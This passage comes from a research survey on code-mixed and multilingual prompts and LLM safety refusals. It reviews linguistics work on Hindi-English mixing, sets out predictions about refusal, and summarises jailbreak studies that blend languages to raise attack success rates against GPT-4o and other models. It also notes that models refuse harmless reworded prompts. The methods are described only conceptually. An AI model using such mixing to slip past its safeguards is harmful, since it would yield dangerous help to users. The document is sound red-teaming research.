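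Speech shows a similar preference for nouns. Myslín and Levy, in *Codeswitching and predictability of meaning in discourse*, analysed three hours of conversation among five Czech–English bilinguals in California. They divided it into 3,201 intonation units, which are stretches of speech with a single melody, each roughly a clause long. About 23% of the units mixed languages, and the most common switch was a single English word at the end. For the two oldest speakers, they compared 253 units that ended in one English word with 472 that stayed in Czech. Nouns were more likely to be in English and verbs less likely, and word class explained more than any other factor they tested. Both speakers also tended to repeat a word in the language they had last used for it, so a term that enters a conversation in English will often remain English.

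Verbs are harder to insert because they usually need endings. Hindi speakers solve this with a compound verb, in which an English word supplies the meaning and a Hindi "light verb", usually *karna* ("to do"), takes the endings. *Mujhe apni booking cancel karni hai* means "I need to cancel my booking". *Karni* agrees with *booking*, which is feminine in Hindi, while *cancel* never changes. Other languages have such verbs too, and *From Colombo to Athens* (2016) examines them as both a regional trait and a possible universal one.

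Compound verbs matter for safety experiments because they let a speaker put both the action and its object in English while the grammar stays Hindi. English has no equally ordinary way to use a Hindi verb, so the English-framed window sentence, *make this khidki saaf*, had to use an adjective. This is another reason the English-framed version of a request may sound less natural than the Hindi-framed one. Compound verbs also complicate MacSwan's suggestion that the language of the verb might explain a difference in refusals, because in *cancel karna* a Hindi verb controls the word order and an English verb names the action.

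Many Hindi speakers find it hard to avoid inserting English. In an experiment described in *What is India speaking* (2014), Hindi–English bilinguals had to speak only Hindi, but on average 18.26% of their words were still English. They used both single English words and longer phrases, and the total per speaker ranged from three English words to 444.

### Switched words are harder to predict

In a conversation that Myslín and Levy studied, a speaker tries to talk a friend out of seeing a woman. The speaker says she is *in need*, *a potřebuje entertainment* ("and she needs entertainment"). The speaker introduces the idea of need in English, repeats it in Czech once it is familiar, and then uses English for the new idea, *entertainment*. Myslín and Levy propose that bilinguals use their less frequent language to mark information that a listener could not easily guess.

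To test this, they replaced the last word of each unit with a tone and asked eleven other Czech–English bilinguals to guess it. The guessers heard the conversation up to that point, had six tries and could answer in either language, so the task measured how predictable the meaning was. On average, 25.4% of guessers found the meanings that the speakers had expressed in English, compared with 41.9% for those in Czech. Less predictable meanings were still more likely to be expressed in English after the researchers controlled for word length, concreteness and who else was in the room. But the study covered only two speakers, and for one of them the link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

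Calvillo and colleagues estimated predictability with a language model. Their measure, surprisal, is high when a word is improbable given the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured here in bits, and each extra bit halves the word's probability, so a word with a one-in-eight chance of coming next has a surprisal of 3 bits. Bilingual students translated the mixed sentences fully into Chinese, and Calvillo and colleagues paired each translation with a similarly built sentence that had never contained English. Words that the writers had switched had higher surprisal than words at the matching points in the paired sentences, even after controls for length, frequency and grammatical role. Entropy, the general uncertainty before a word, made no difference. Calvillo and colleagues suggest that writers already know what they mean, so the number of ways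 a sentence could continue hardly matters to them.

Bhattacharya replicated the effect but found it was small. Switched words were only about 1 bit more surprising than words at the matching points, or about half as probable. Both groups were much more surprising than ordinary words in the all-Chinese sentences, by 4.39 and 3.41 bits respectively. Most of the unpredictability therefore comes from the kind of position where people switch, and comparatively little is specific to the sentences where they actually did. When Bhattacharya compared switched words with randomly chosen ordinary ones, the Chinese word's rarity also predicted switching far more strongly than its surprisal did, with coefficients of 0.89 and 0.02 on the same scale.

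The English words were even less predictable than their Chinese equivalents, relative to what is normal in each language. This counts against the theory that people switch simply because the English word comes to mind more easily. They may switch partly to alert the reader, although Bhattacharya presents that as speculation. The main estimates for the posts also come from models trained on Wikipedia, so they only roughly indicate which words come easily to students writing about renting a flat.

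The jargon that Bhattacharya set aside is at least as relevant to safety. It included housing terms such as *lease* and *studio*, which made up about 20% of the switched words, and technical terms such as *email* and *PhD*, which made up another 5%. Many of these students probably first rented a home after moving to the United States, so they learned the vocabulary there. People who learn about computers or chemistry in English may likewise keep the English terms when they discuss those subjects in Hindi.

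The hardest word to guess is often the one that reveals what a request is for. In *Tell me an easy way to clean this window*, a listener who missed *way* could fill it in, but might not guess *window*. If bilinguals tend to switch languages for unpredictable words, the word that reveals the purpose of a harmful Hinglish request will often be in English. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because these corpora contain forum posts and conversations, and people may write to a chatbot differently.

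### Swearing and negative opinion

Abusive words seem to follow a different pattern from technical vocabulary. In *The emotional force of swearwords and taboo words in the speech of multilinguals* (Dewaele, 2004), 1,039 multilingual people answered a web questionnaire and rated swear words and taboo words as strongest in their first language and progressively weaker in languages they had learned later. Most Hinglish speakers' first language is Hindi, so we would expect them to swear in Hindi.

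Hindi-English bilinguals on Twitter apparently prefer Hindi for negative opinions and swearing. Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*, collected 430,000 tweets about Indian sport, films, politics and current events. To study mixing more closely, they examined 3,357 tweets that contained at least five consecutive words of Hindi and five of English. The Hindi parts had 2.2 negative opinions for every positive one, and the English parts had 0.34. Over 90% of the swear words were in the Hindi parts.

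The finding about sentiment is less secure than the one about swearing. Software assigned the sentiment labels and was right on only about 63% of mixed tweets. It also used swear words as a cue, so some of the apparent link between Hindi and negative opinion may come from the swearing itself. Rudra and colleagues therefore treat their figures as descriptive and don't claim a formal statistical test. The five-word minimum also limits the findings because it selects tweets that alternate between long stretches of each language and leaves out those with a single inserted noun.

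Other work also points to Hindi as the language of swearing. A study by Grover, Agarwal and colleagues is titled *I may talk in English but gaali toh Hindi mein hi denge* ("but I'll swear only in Hindi"). According to Tatariya, Lent and colleagues (2024), in *Sociolinguistically Informed Interpretability*, it found a preference for Hindi, although the most common single swear word among Hinglish speakers online was English. *'Bad' Indian English on Reddit* reports extensive multilingual swearing in two Indian discussion forums, including common Hindi swear words. When people swear in those English-language forums, they can put a Hindi word into an English sentence, whereas with technical terms speakers usually put an English word into a Hindi sentence.

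The tendency to be negative in a first language and positive in English is not universal. Bontempo (2026), in *EnTaCs*, analysed 28,205 Tamil–English YouTube comments and found that English made up 34.3% of the words in positive comments and 24.8% in negative ones. The direction matches the Hindi results, but sentiment explained only about 1% of the variation in how much English people used. In *MaCmS* (2024), a collection of comments that mix Magahi, Hindi and English, the negative language was Hindi and not the home language, Magahi. The paper suggests this is because some of the comments were on videos about the dominance of Hindi over the Magahi community. Calvillo and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, mention that some bilinguals also change language to distance themselves from an embarrassing or emotional subject. A person with an embarrassing request might therefore choose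 English because it feels less strong.

### Five predictions

These findings suggest five predictions about when a model will refuse. All five are inferences from the work of linguists and corpus researchers, who did not propose them and mostly were not writing about language models. The first two also assume that the model refuses harmful requests more reliably in English alone than in Hindi alone, probably because its safety training was mostly in English. If it refused equally reliably in both, swapping which language supplies the grammar and which supplies the content words would reveal little.

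Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests in English and 60% in Hindi. If only one part of the sentence mattered, the model would refuse 90% of the mixed versions when that part was in English and 60% when it was in Hindi.

| Version | Refusals if only content words matter | Refusals if only grammar matters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 90% |
| Hindi | 60% | 60% |
| Hindi grammar, English content words | 90% | 60% |
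| English grammar, Hindi content words | 60% | 90% |

The reversal contrast is the difference in refusal rate between the two mixed versions, calculated by subtracting the last row from the one above it. It is +30 percentage points when content words matter and −30 when grammar matters. A contrast of zero would be ambiguous because it could also occur if grammar and content words mattered equally. The model might then refuse 75% of both mixed versions, even though each part had an effect.

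The first prediction is that refusal will follow the language of the harmful words if harm recognition rests on content words. This assumes that a few nouns and verbs usually carry the harm, that the model has learned to connect the English ones with refusal more firmly than the Hindi ones, and that it can make this connection whatever grammar surrounds them. Ordinary Hinglish would then be fairly safe, because speakers tend to insert English nouns and can use compound verbs to put the action in English too. The same mechanism should also cause the model to refuse some harmless questions. A model that reacted to *kill* alone might refuse *Is process ko kill kaise karun?*, which asks how to stop a computer program. The prediction should fail for requests that are harmful only because of how innocent words combine.

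Prediction 2 is that refusal will follow the matrix language if harm recognition depends on grammatical cues, such as English ways of phrasing a request, or on an encoding of the whole request shaped by the language of the grammar. Inserting English nouns into a Hindi sentence would then do little to restore refusals, and the most natural kind of Hinglish would be among the riskiest. The premise about whole-request encoding is the weaker of the two, because the language with the most words might determine the encoding instead. A fair test would have to keep the number of words in each language equal.

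Prediction 3 is that a model will recognise harm more often in natural mixes that keep English technical words than in artificial mixes that translate them. A harmless pair of sentences shows the difference between the two kinds of mix.

- *Is naye computer par printer aasani se kaise install karun?*
- *Is new sanganak par mudrak easily kaise sthapit karun?*

Two prompts with Hindi grammar can both ask how to install a printer easily on a new computer. The first keeps the words that Hindi speakers normally borrow from English. The second translates those words into Hindi and puts ordinary words in English instead, which hardly anyone would do. Models should refuse harmful requests more often in the first kind of mix if speakers often keep technical terms in English, models have therefore seen *computer* far more often than *sanganak*, and recognising harm depends on familiar content words.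 If only grammar mattered, refusal rates should be similar for both kinds. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because a model might miss the harm in an artificial mix simply because it doesn't know a rare Hindi word.

Prediction 4 is that replacing English content words with Hindi ones will reduce refusals more for technical requests than for abusive ones. People tend to choose Hindi for swearing and English for technical terms, so models have probably seen many abusive words in Hindi and few technical ones. Developers can also train on mixed-language comments labelled for offensive language, such as the Tamil–English ones that Bontempo used. But people can ask a chatbot for an insulting message without swearing, so swearing is an imperfect guide to how they word such requests. The prediction also depends on the community, as the Magahi comments suggest.

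Technical requests with Hindi grammar and English nouns are more useful than naturally occurring abuse for separating Predictions 1 and 2, because their grammar and content words are already in different languages. Abuse would be poor material if people tend to switch to Hindi for a whole angry passage, since the grammar and content words would then change together.

The fifth prediction is that if models have learned natural patterns of mixing, they will respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical switches. In the Hindi-framed request *Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy method batao*, replacing *ka* with *of* keeps the content words and the number of language changes the same, but produces a sentence a bilingual speaker would be unlikely to say. Bhattacharya describes a proposed constraint that rules out switching small grammatical words except as part of a longer phrase. The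 Matrix Language Frame model would also predict *ka* here.

This is the weakest of the five predictions, because it doesn't specify a direction. An odd sentence might confuse a model and lead it to miss the harm, or might look suspicious and lead it to refuse. Either result would fit the prediction, so only finding no difference would count against it. Even a clear difference would not show that the model had learned a rule of grammar, since it might only be responding to *karne of* as a rare sequence of words.

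### Theories of speakers and the behaviour of models

The main objection to applying these theories to language models is that they describe people. Myslín and Levy explain a switch by what a listener can guess, and Dewaele's results concern how strong a word feels to someone who learned it in childhood. A language model reading a prompt has no listener to help and no childhood language, and it may not divide a mixed sentence into grammar and inserted words. On this view, findings about speakers give no reason to expect any particular pattern of refusals.

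The theories still give a fairly good idea of which sentences people write in prompts, and therefore which ones a model is likely to receive. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot treats Hinglish speakers should test Hindi sentences with English nouns and compound verbs, regardless of how the model processes them. Some doubt remains, because the students in Curaçao and Aruba rarely mixed languages within a message to a chatbot.

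The reply is less certain for training data, because it assumes that models learn speakers' habits from text. Tatariya and colleagues provide some evidence that they can. They trained three language models to label the emotion in Hinglish tweets, then used a method called LIME to estimate which words had influenced each model's answer. English words were more likely to push the models towards "joy", and Hindi words towards "anger". The models sometimes applied this pattern where it didn't hold. For example, they labelled an angry tweet as joyful because it contained a positive-sounding English phrase.

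However, that experiment made the association easy to learn. The models trained on 14,000 tweets with emotion labels, and in the sample the researchers examined, English made up 40% of the joyful tweets and 15% of the angry ones. The effect was also slight. In the joyful tweets that the models labelled correctly, English made up 48% of the words that pushed them towards that answer and 44% of all words. A chat model gets no such labels in pretraining, so it may learn the association less readily.

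Some results suggest that models handle less natural mixing slightly better. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, native speakers judged mixed questions more natural when the other language supplied the grammar, but models answered slightly better when English did. They averaged 14.9 out of 100 with English grammar and 14.4 with the other language's grammar, compared with 16.9 for the original English questions. If familiarity with natural mixing mattered most, we would expect the opposite order. The gap is small, and not every model showed it. Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.4 with English grammar and 17.7 with the other language's grammar. Still, if models understand requests with English grammar better, they could refuse them more often, which would look like support for Prediction 2.

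A likely reason is that models train mainly on monolingual text, as Gupta and colleagues point out. This is a serious problem for Prediction 5, which requires a model to have learned where people switch. It matters less for Predictions 3 and 4, because a model can learn that *printer* is common and *mudrak* is rare without training on any mixed sentences. Predictions 1 and 2 use little from linguistics beyond a way of dividing the sentence, and experiments can test whether that division affects a model without assuming that the model resembles a speaker.

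Familiarity with a word also doesn't guarantee refusal. A model trained on a lot of abusive Hindi text may interpret such language accurately and still generate more of it. Whether it refuses depends largely on the safety examples in its later training.

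## How much safety behaviour falls on code-mixed prompts

Comparisons of mixed and unmixed harmful requests have produced conflicting results. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of work on code-mixed language models, describes mixing within a sentence as "a potent method for circumventing safety filters", which fits the best-known early experiment. Later experiments used sentences closer to ordinary bilingual speech, and in most of them the effect was small or absent when English was part of the mix. The studies also differ in which language supplied the grammar, so they are relevant to the first two predictions, although none was designed to test them.

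### Prompts that mix many languages

Yoo and colleagues started from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that people had translated into nine other languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each prompt and asked it to combine them into one query. The queries averaged 7.83 languages. The attack success rate against GPT-4o was 13.65% with the English prompts and 26.03% with the combined queries. GPT-4o also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

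The rate at least roughly doubled for the six models with full results. The average rose from 14.2% to 30.4%, an increase of about 114%, which is much larger than the 46.7% given in the paper's summary.

These queries have no clear matrix language. English supplied the largest share of the tokens, but only 20.9%, and each of the other languages supplied between 7.5% and 10.4%. A fifth of the text is rarely enough to supply the grammar, which took more than half the words in the invented sentence about *my Schwester*. Some individual queries may have had a grammatical frame in English or another language, but Yoo and colleagues did not sort them by grammar.

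Comparing mixed prompts with English ones also makes the effect of mixing look larger. GPT-4o's attack success rate was already 21.02% when the prompts were entirely in Javanese, a low-resource language in the mix, and mixing added only about five points to that. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a lower attack success rate on the mixed queries (3.18%) than on queries entirely in Chinese (6.35%) or Korean (13.40%). Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on these requests, because most of them came from a collection Anthropic had published.

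Misunderstanding does not seem to explain most of the rise in successful attacks. When Yoo and colleagues used a language model's translations instead of human ones, GPT-4o's comprehension score on the mixed queries rose from 67.22% to 87.30%, close to its score in English. The attack success rate was still 23.46%. Yoo and colleagues think the human translations contained more slang, which made the queries harder to follow and the harm harder to spot.

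In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) mixed languages even more thoroughly. They translated each word of 120 harmful requests separately into a language chosen at random from a fixed set, usually of four. They kept a mixed request only if its translation back into English had nearly the same meaning as the original. With Dutch, French, German and Italian as the set, the window request might become *Vertel moi ein facile manier zu nettoyer questa Fenster*.

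The words in that sentence follow English order, but none of them is English, and the grammatical words come from several other languages. No language satisfies both of Myers-Scotton's principles, so the sentence has no matrix language.

In Song and colleagues' best-known result, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 40.34% of requests in one combination of languages, compared with none in English. But they also told the model to answer in the same mixture. In a smaller test with three combinations, they separated the effect of the mixed request from that of the mixed answer.

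| Request | Answer | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1.67% | 0% |
| English | Mixed | 21.01–24.58% | 0% |
| Mixed | English | 33.70–38.98% | 10.00–15.97% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 49.50–57.46% | 27.12–31.09% |

For GPT-4o, mixing languages only in the request produced between a third and a half of the full effect. The older GPT-3.5 became much less safe even on plain English requests when it had to answer in several languages. The third row is the relevant one for people who write to a chatbot in Hinglish, because they do not usually ask for a reply in four languages.

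The scoring method is a further problem. Song and colleagues translated each response into English and scored it with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, insulting, profane and so on. They counted a response as unsafe if any of ten scores, including one for flirtation, exceeded 0.3. Dangerous instructions in a calm tone could pass this test, and a crude but useless answer could fail it, so the percentages don't measure how often the responses contained usable harmful content.

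Song and colleagues measured how uncertain GPT-3.5 was about the first token of its answer, to see whether this could explain its unsafe answers. The model was more uncertain on mixed requests than on single-language ones, even when its answer was safe. Song and colleagues suggest that mixing makes the model less confident and therefore more prone to error. But a model that may begin its answer in any of four languages will be less certain of its first token anyway, as they partly acknowledge, so the measurement does little to explain the unsafe answers.

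### Spoken requests in two languages

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested mixes that bilingual people might say. They translated 100 harmful requests into German, Spanish, French and Italian, then had GPT-4o combine the versions in pairs by replacing about 40% to 60% of the words. They used speech software to read the requests aloud, had native speakers check them, and tested nine models that accept audio.

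Whenever a pair included English, the other language supplied the grammar, so these requests resemble *Mujhe is window ko clean karne ka easy method batao*, with European languages in place of Hindi. Ceccatelli and colleagues chose this arrangement because they considered it more natural. They did not control which language the harmful words were in.

GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into refusals, irrelevant answers and answers that complied at least partly with the harmful request. The averages across the nine models were as follows.

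| Requests | Refused | Irrelevant | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed, five languages together | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% |
| Mixed, including English | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% |
| Mixed, without English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% |

Unsafe answers rose by only 0.62 percentage points when the code-mixed prompts included English. When they didn't, unsafe answers rose by 4.53 points and refusals fell by almost 12 points. Most of the lost refusals became irrelevant answers.

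Only six of the nine models were least safe on mixes without English and safest on unmixed requests, though Ceccatelli and colleagues describe this order as consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3n, both from Google, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers when English was in the mix than when the requests were unmixed. Gemma 4 showed the largest change in the expected direction, with unsafe answers rising from 24.20% to 29.75%.

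The rate for SALMoNN, an older open model, fell instead, from 24.80% on unmixed requests to 19.50% on mixes that included English and 10.67% on mixes without English. But SALMoNN also refused 61.8% of harmless unmixed requests and scored under 4% on a speech transcription test, so its extra refusals of mixed speech are poor evidence that it recognised harm.

The unmixed figure pools five languages, and English was usually the safest of them. If, for illustration, the unsafe rate were 12% in English and averaged 17.5% in the other four languages, the pooled rate would be 16.4%, almost exactly the reported one. The 17.01% for mixes that include English would then be five points worse than English alone but slightly better than the average for the other four languages. The pooled comparison hides both differences. It also exaggerates the effect of mixing two languages other than English, because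 the baseline for those mixes should not include English.

To check whether the models had simply misunderstood, Ceccatelli and colleagues built harmless requests in the same way. The models properly answered 70.9% of the unmixed requests and 55.7% of those mixed without English, so comprehension did suffer. The researchers argue that misunderstanding alone would have reduced unsafe answers, because a model has to understand a harmful request to give a relevant harmful reply. That is convincing for requests that a model misreads completely. But a model might also follow the general topic and miss the one word that made the request harmful. Misunderstanding would then increase unsafe answers.

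The result for mixes without English is also the least certain of the three. On a sample of 180 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 92.2% of the time when English was in the mix and 76.7% when it was not. Almost all disagreements between annotators were about whether an answer was irrelevant or harmful, which directly affects the unsafe rate.

### English sentences with Chinese noun phrases

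In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used the opposite arrangement, in which the grammar is English. They took 370 harmful English requests from two public test sets and used a program to replace the noun phrases with Chinese ones, leaving the verbs in English. A harmless equivalent would be *Tell me an easy way to clean 这扇窗户*, where the Chinese means "this window". Many of the inserted phrases contain more than one word, so some are what Myers-Scotton would call embedded-language islands.

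They also tested each request as a paraphrase, a full Chinese translation and an indirect question. Five models received the same wording. A Claude model then judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained harmful content of practical use.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, mixed | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, mixed | Unsafe, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% |
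| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 76.8% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 63.2% | 14.9% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 76.5% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 20.0% |

Mixing barely changed how often four of the five models gave unsafe answers, and it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers by more than half. Across four rewordings and five models, only six of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Five of those were falls in unsafe answers, and the sixth was a rise for GPT-4o-mini on the full Chinese translation.

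These tests could have missed moderate effects. They use only the requests whose outcome changed between two versions, typically about 26 of the 370. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the tests could reliably detect an effect only if at least 78% of those changes went in the same direction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers to mixed requests than to English ones, but it also refused less often, so the drop does not necessarily mean that it detected harm more often. Refusals and unsafe answers together made up 86.3% of its responses in English and 69.7% on mixed requests. At least 30% of its responses to mixed requests were therefore neither. Some of these may have been vague or off topic. Others may have been cut off before the harmful detail, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because they capped answers at 256 tokens, or very roughly 200 English words.

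GPT-4o-mini's results are the most useful for the first two predictions, because it was the only one of the five models that was significantly safer in English than in Chinese. Its unsafe rate on the mixed requests stayed at the English level. If the language of the nouns had been decisive, the rate should have moved towards the 13.5% it had in Chinese. The unchanged rate fits the prediction about grammar, but also the idea that the English verbs were enough for the model to detect the harm. Zhou and colleagues did not test Chinese sentences with English nouns, which might have distinguished between the two explanations.

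### Why several wordings reveal more than the worst one

The averages conceal a good deal of movement, because a model might fail on one request only in English and on another only in the mix. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues counted how many requests produced an unsafe answer in at least one of the five versions, which they call the union. Let uᵢf be 1 if request i produced an unsafe answer in version f, and 0 otherwise. With n requests:

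worst single version = the largest value, over versions f, of (1/n) × Σᵢ uᵢf

union = (1/n) × Σᵢ (the largest value of uᵢf over versions f)

If requests 1 to 10 in a set of 100 fail in English and requests 6 to 15 fail when code-mixed, 15% fail in at least one version. Five of those requests were safe in English and failed only when code-mixed. Comparing the overall unsafe rates would not show this effect, because both are 10%.

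Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst single version was the original English, at 14.9%, but its union across all five versions was 27.8%. GPT-4o's worst version was at 7.0% and its union was 12.4%. Some gap is unsurprising because the union can never be smaller than the worst version. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so we need to check whether the gap comes from the wording or merely from asking five times.

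Zhou and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could turn safe answers into unsafe ones. They sent the original English wording of 370 requests five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, with the models set to choose their most likely words. DeepSeek-V3's answers differed in wording 98% of the time, but none of the requests moved from safe to unsafe for either model. When the wording of the requests changed, 9.2% became newly unsafe for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so repetition alone can't account for those failures.

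The check left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest union, and repeated only the English version, although answers to more unusual wording might vary more between runs. Ordinary chatbots also choose their words with more randomness than these models did. The union covers all five versions, so it does not isolate the effect of code-mixing.

Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 safe prompts, 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other version. By comparison, 5.4% to 13.0% of harmful prompts newly drew an unsafe answer. Zhou and colleagues think models may be generally unstable when wording changes, rather than specifically weaker at safety, but their harmless prompts did not match the harmful ones in topic.

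### Explaining the disagreement

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Matrix language | Source of the harmful words | Models | Unmixed baseline | Judge | Unsafe responses, unmixed and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | None clear | Any of ten languages | Ten text models | English, plus other languages separately | GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 13.65% and 26.03% |
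| Song and colleagues | None | Random, word by word | Seven text models | English, plus other languages separately | Toxicity scores | GPT-4o: 0% and 10.00–15.97% with English answers, up to 40.34% with mixed answers |
| Ceccatelli and colleagues | Never English in a mix | Either language in the pair | Nine audio models | Five languages pooled | GPT-4.1 | Mean: 16.39%, then 17.01% with English in the mix and 20.92% without |
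| Zhou and colleagues | English | Chinese for nouns, English for verbs | Five text models | English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Little change for four models; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 14.9% and 6.5% |

One possible explanation, which Zhou and colleagues suggest, is that models have improved since 2024. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) supports this for fully translated prompts. The researchers sent newer models MultiJail prompts in four low-resource languages and read all the answers themselves. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu. Newer models aren't always safer, though. In the speech experiment, Gemma 4 gave far more unsafe answers than the earlier Gemma 3n, even to unmixed requests.

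Age also can't be the whole explanation, because all four studies tested some form of GPT-4o and still got different results.

| Type of mix | GPT-4o, unsafe when unmixed | GPT-4o, unsafe when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| About eight languages | 13.65% | 26.03% |
| Four languages, none of them English, with an English answer | 0% | 10.00–15.97% |
| Two languages, neither of them English, spoken | 6.80% | 16.83% |
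| Another language's grammar with English words, spoken | 6.80% | 7.75% |
| English grammar with Chinese noun phrases | 5.4% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o became clearly less safe in the first three rows, where the requests contained little or no English. Its safety hardly changed in the last two, where English supplied either the grammar or a large share of the words. This suggests that the amount of English in a request may matter more than language mixing itself.

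Some of Song and colleagues' other results point the same way. When they mixed only two languages, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 4.17% of requests in English and Chinese, 12.50% in Dutch and French, and 23.08% in Vietnamese and Thai. The English and Chinese rate represents five requests out of 120, compared with four in Chinese alone. But four-language Germanic mixes differed by only a few requests, with unsafe response rates of 8.33% and 10.00% for two that included English and 10.83% for one that didn't. Song and colleagues also chose words at random, which gave English a much smaller role in those mixes than it has in ordinary Hinglish.

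The studies can be compared only roughly, because they used different harmful requests and probably different versions of GPT-4o, one of which took speech as input. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on plain English ranged from 0% to 13.65% across the studies, a spread about as large as the biggest effects of code-mixing. Differences between the judges must account for part of that spread, since one scored toxic language while another checked whether the response gave practical help.

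Even if the pattern is real, it does not show whether grammar or content words explain it. A request with Hindi grammar and English nouns contains a lot of English, and so does one with English grammar and Hindi nouns. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) swaps the roles of two languages within the same request by translating either the instruction or the harmful content, but none of the four studies did this.

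### Current frontier models

Published tests of the strongest recent models rarely address code-mixing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The description of this test does not mention mixed prompts, although it would be easy to add Hinglish to a set that already includes Hindi and English.

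The model avoided helping with 94.67% of these requests when testers used it without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything), and 99.53% when they used the system prompt from Anthropic's own chatbot. That gap, almost five points, is larger than the average effect of code-mixing in the speech experiment, so a test of code-mixing without a system prompt could give a misleading picture of what the chatbot's users would see. Anthropic also combines all seven languages into one figure, which could hide a weakness in any of them.

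OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test based on difficult conversations from real use. Some of those conversations may well be code-mixed, but an overall score cannot show whether mixing made the model less safe.

There is more evidence on full translation, and it does not suggest that the problem has gone away. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests it had handled safely in English produced an unsafe answer after translation. These rates are far higher than those in the four-language MultiJail test. The choice of languages and the scoring may each explain some of the difference. When Migone calculated the rate in three ways from the same responses, nine of the ten models changed rank.

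Guard classifiers may miss harm in mixed prompts even when the chat model would not. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, compared code-mixed prompts written by people with versions in which software had translated the foreign words into English. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, labelled 2.13% of the prompts unsafe in English but safe when mixed. These were more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English, since it labelled over 90% of prompts safe in either form. Some of these changes may come from the translation, which can make a prompt sound more explicit than its writer intended.

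## Tests that change the language of one part of a request

To learn which part of a mixed request weakens refusal, researchers need to change the language of only one part at a time. Two studies have tried this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models refused less often when only the harmful content was in another language than when only the instruction was. In the other, translating the most toxic words led to fewer harmful answers than translating the milder words around them.

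### Translating the instruction or the harmful content

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a study from October 2026, divides each harmful request into two parts. The request part is what the user wants the assistant to produce, and the operation part is the harmful content it should cover. In the harmless sentence *Write a short guide that can help people clean windows*, the request part would be *write a short guide* and the operation part would be *help people clean windows*. The leftover words, *that can*, form the frame.

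The frame is always in English, but each of the two parts can be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions of every request. The main comparison is between two versions that each have one part in the same foreign language and differ only in which part that is.

- Spanish request part: *Escribe una guía breve that can help people clean windows.*
- Spanish operation part: *Write a short guide that can ayudar a la gente a limpiar ventanas.*

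The study's reversal contrast is the refusal rate when the request part is translated minus the refusal rate when the operation part is translated. A positive value means that models refused more often when the harmful content stayed in English.

The researchers kept the frame in English because switching its language along with that of the request part would have changed two things at once. They therefore call English the matrix language of all nine versions and say their results do not show what happens when the matrix language changes. But Myers-Scotton defines the matrix language clause by clause, and by that definition it does change. In *Escribe una guía breve*, the verb, the article and the word order are all Spanish. Only the relative clause, *that can help people clean windows*, has English grammar. When the operation part is in Spanish instead, both clauses have English grammar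 and the sentence ends in a long Spanish island.

The design also doesn't separate grammar from content words. *Ayudar a la gente a limpiar ventanas* has Spanish function words and word order as well as Spanish nouns and verbs. The contrast can show whether it matters where in the request the foreign language appears.

The requests came from the set of 370 that Zhou and colleagues had used to test different wordings. The researchers sampled 300 that contained both parts and had three language models mark where each part began and ended. At least two models agreed on these boundaries for 245 requests. Google's translation software then translated each part separately, and another model checked that every version was readable and kept the original intent. All nine versions passed for 190 requests. None of these concerned copyright and only three concerned chemical or biological harm, so the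 results are very weak evidence about those subjects.

Each model answered each version once. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, classified each response as a refusal or not. The contrasts are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Refused, all English | Contrast, Spanish | Contrast, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
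| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

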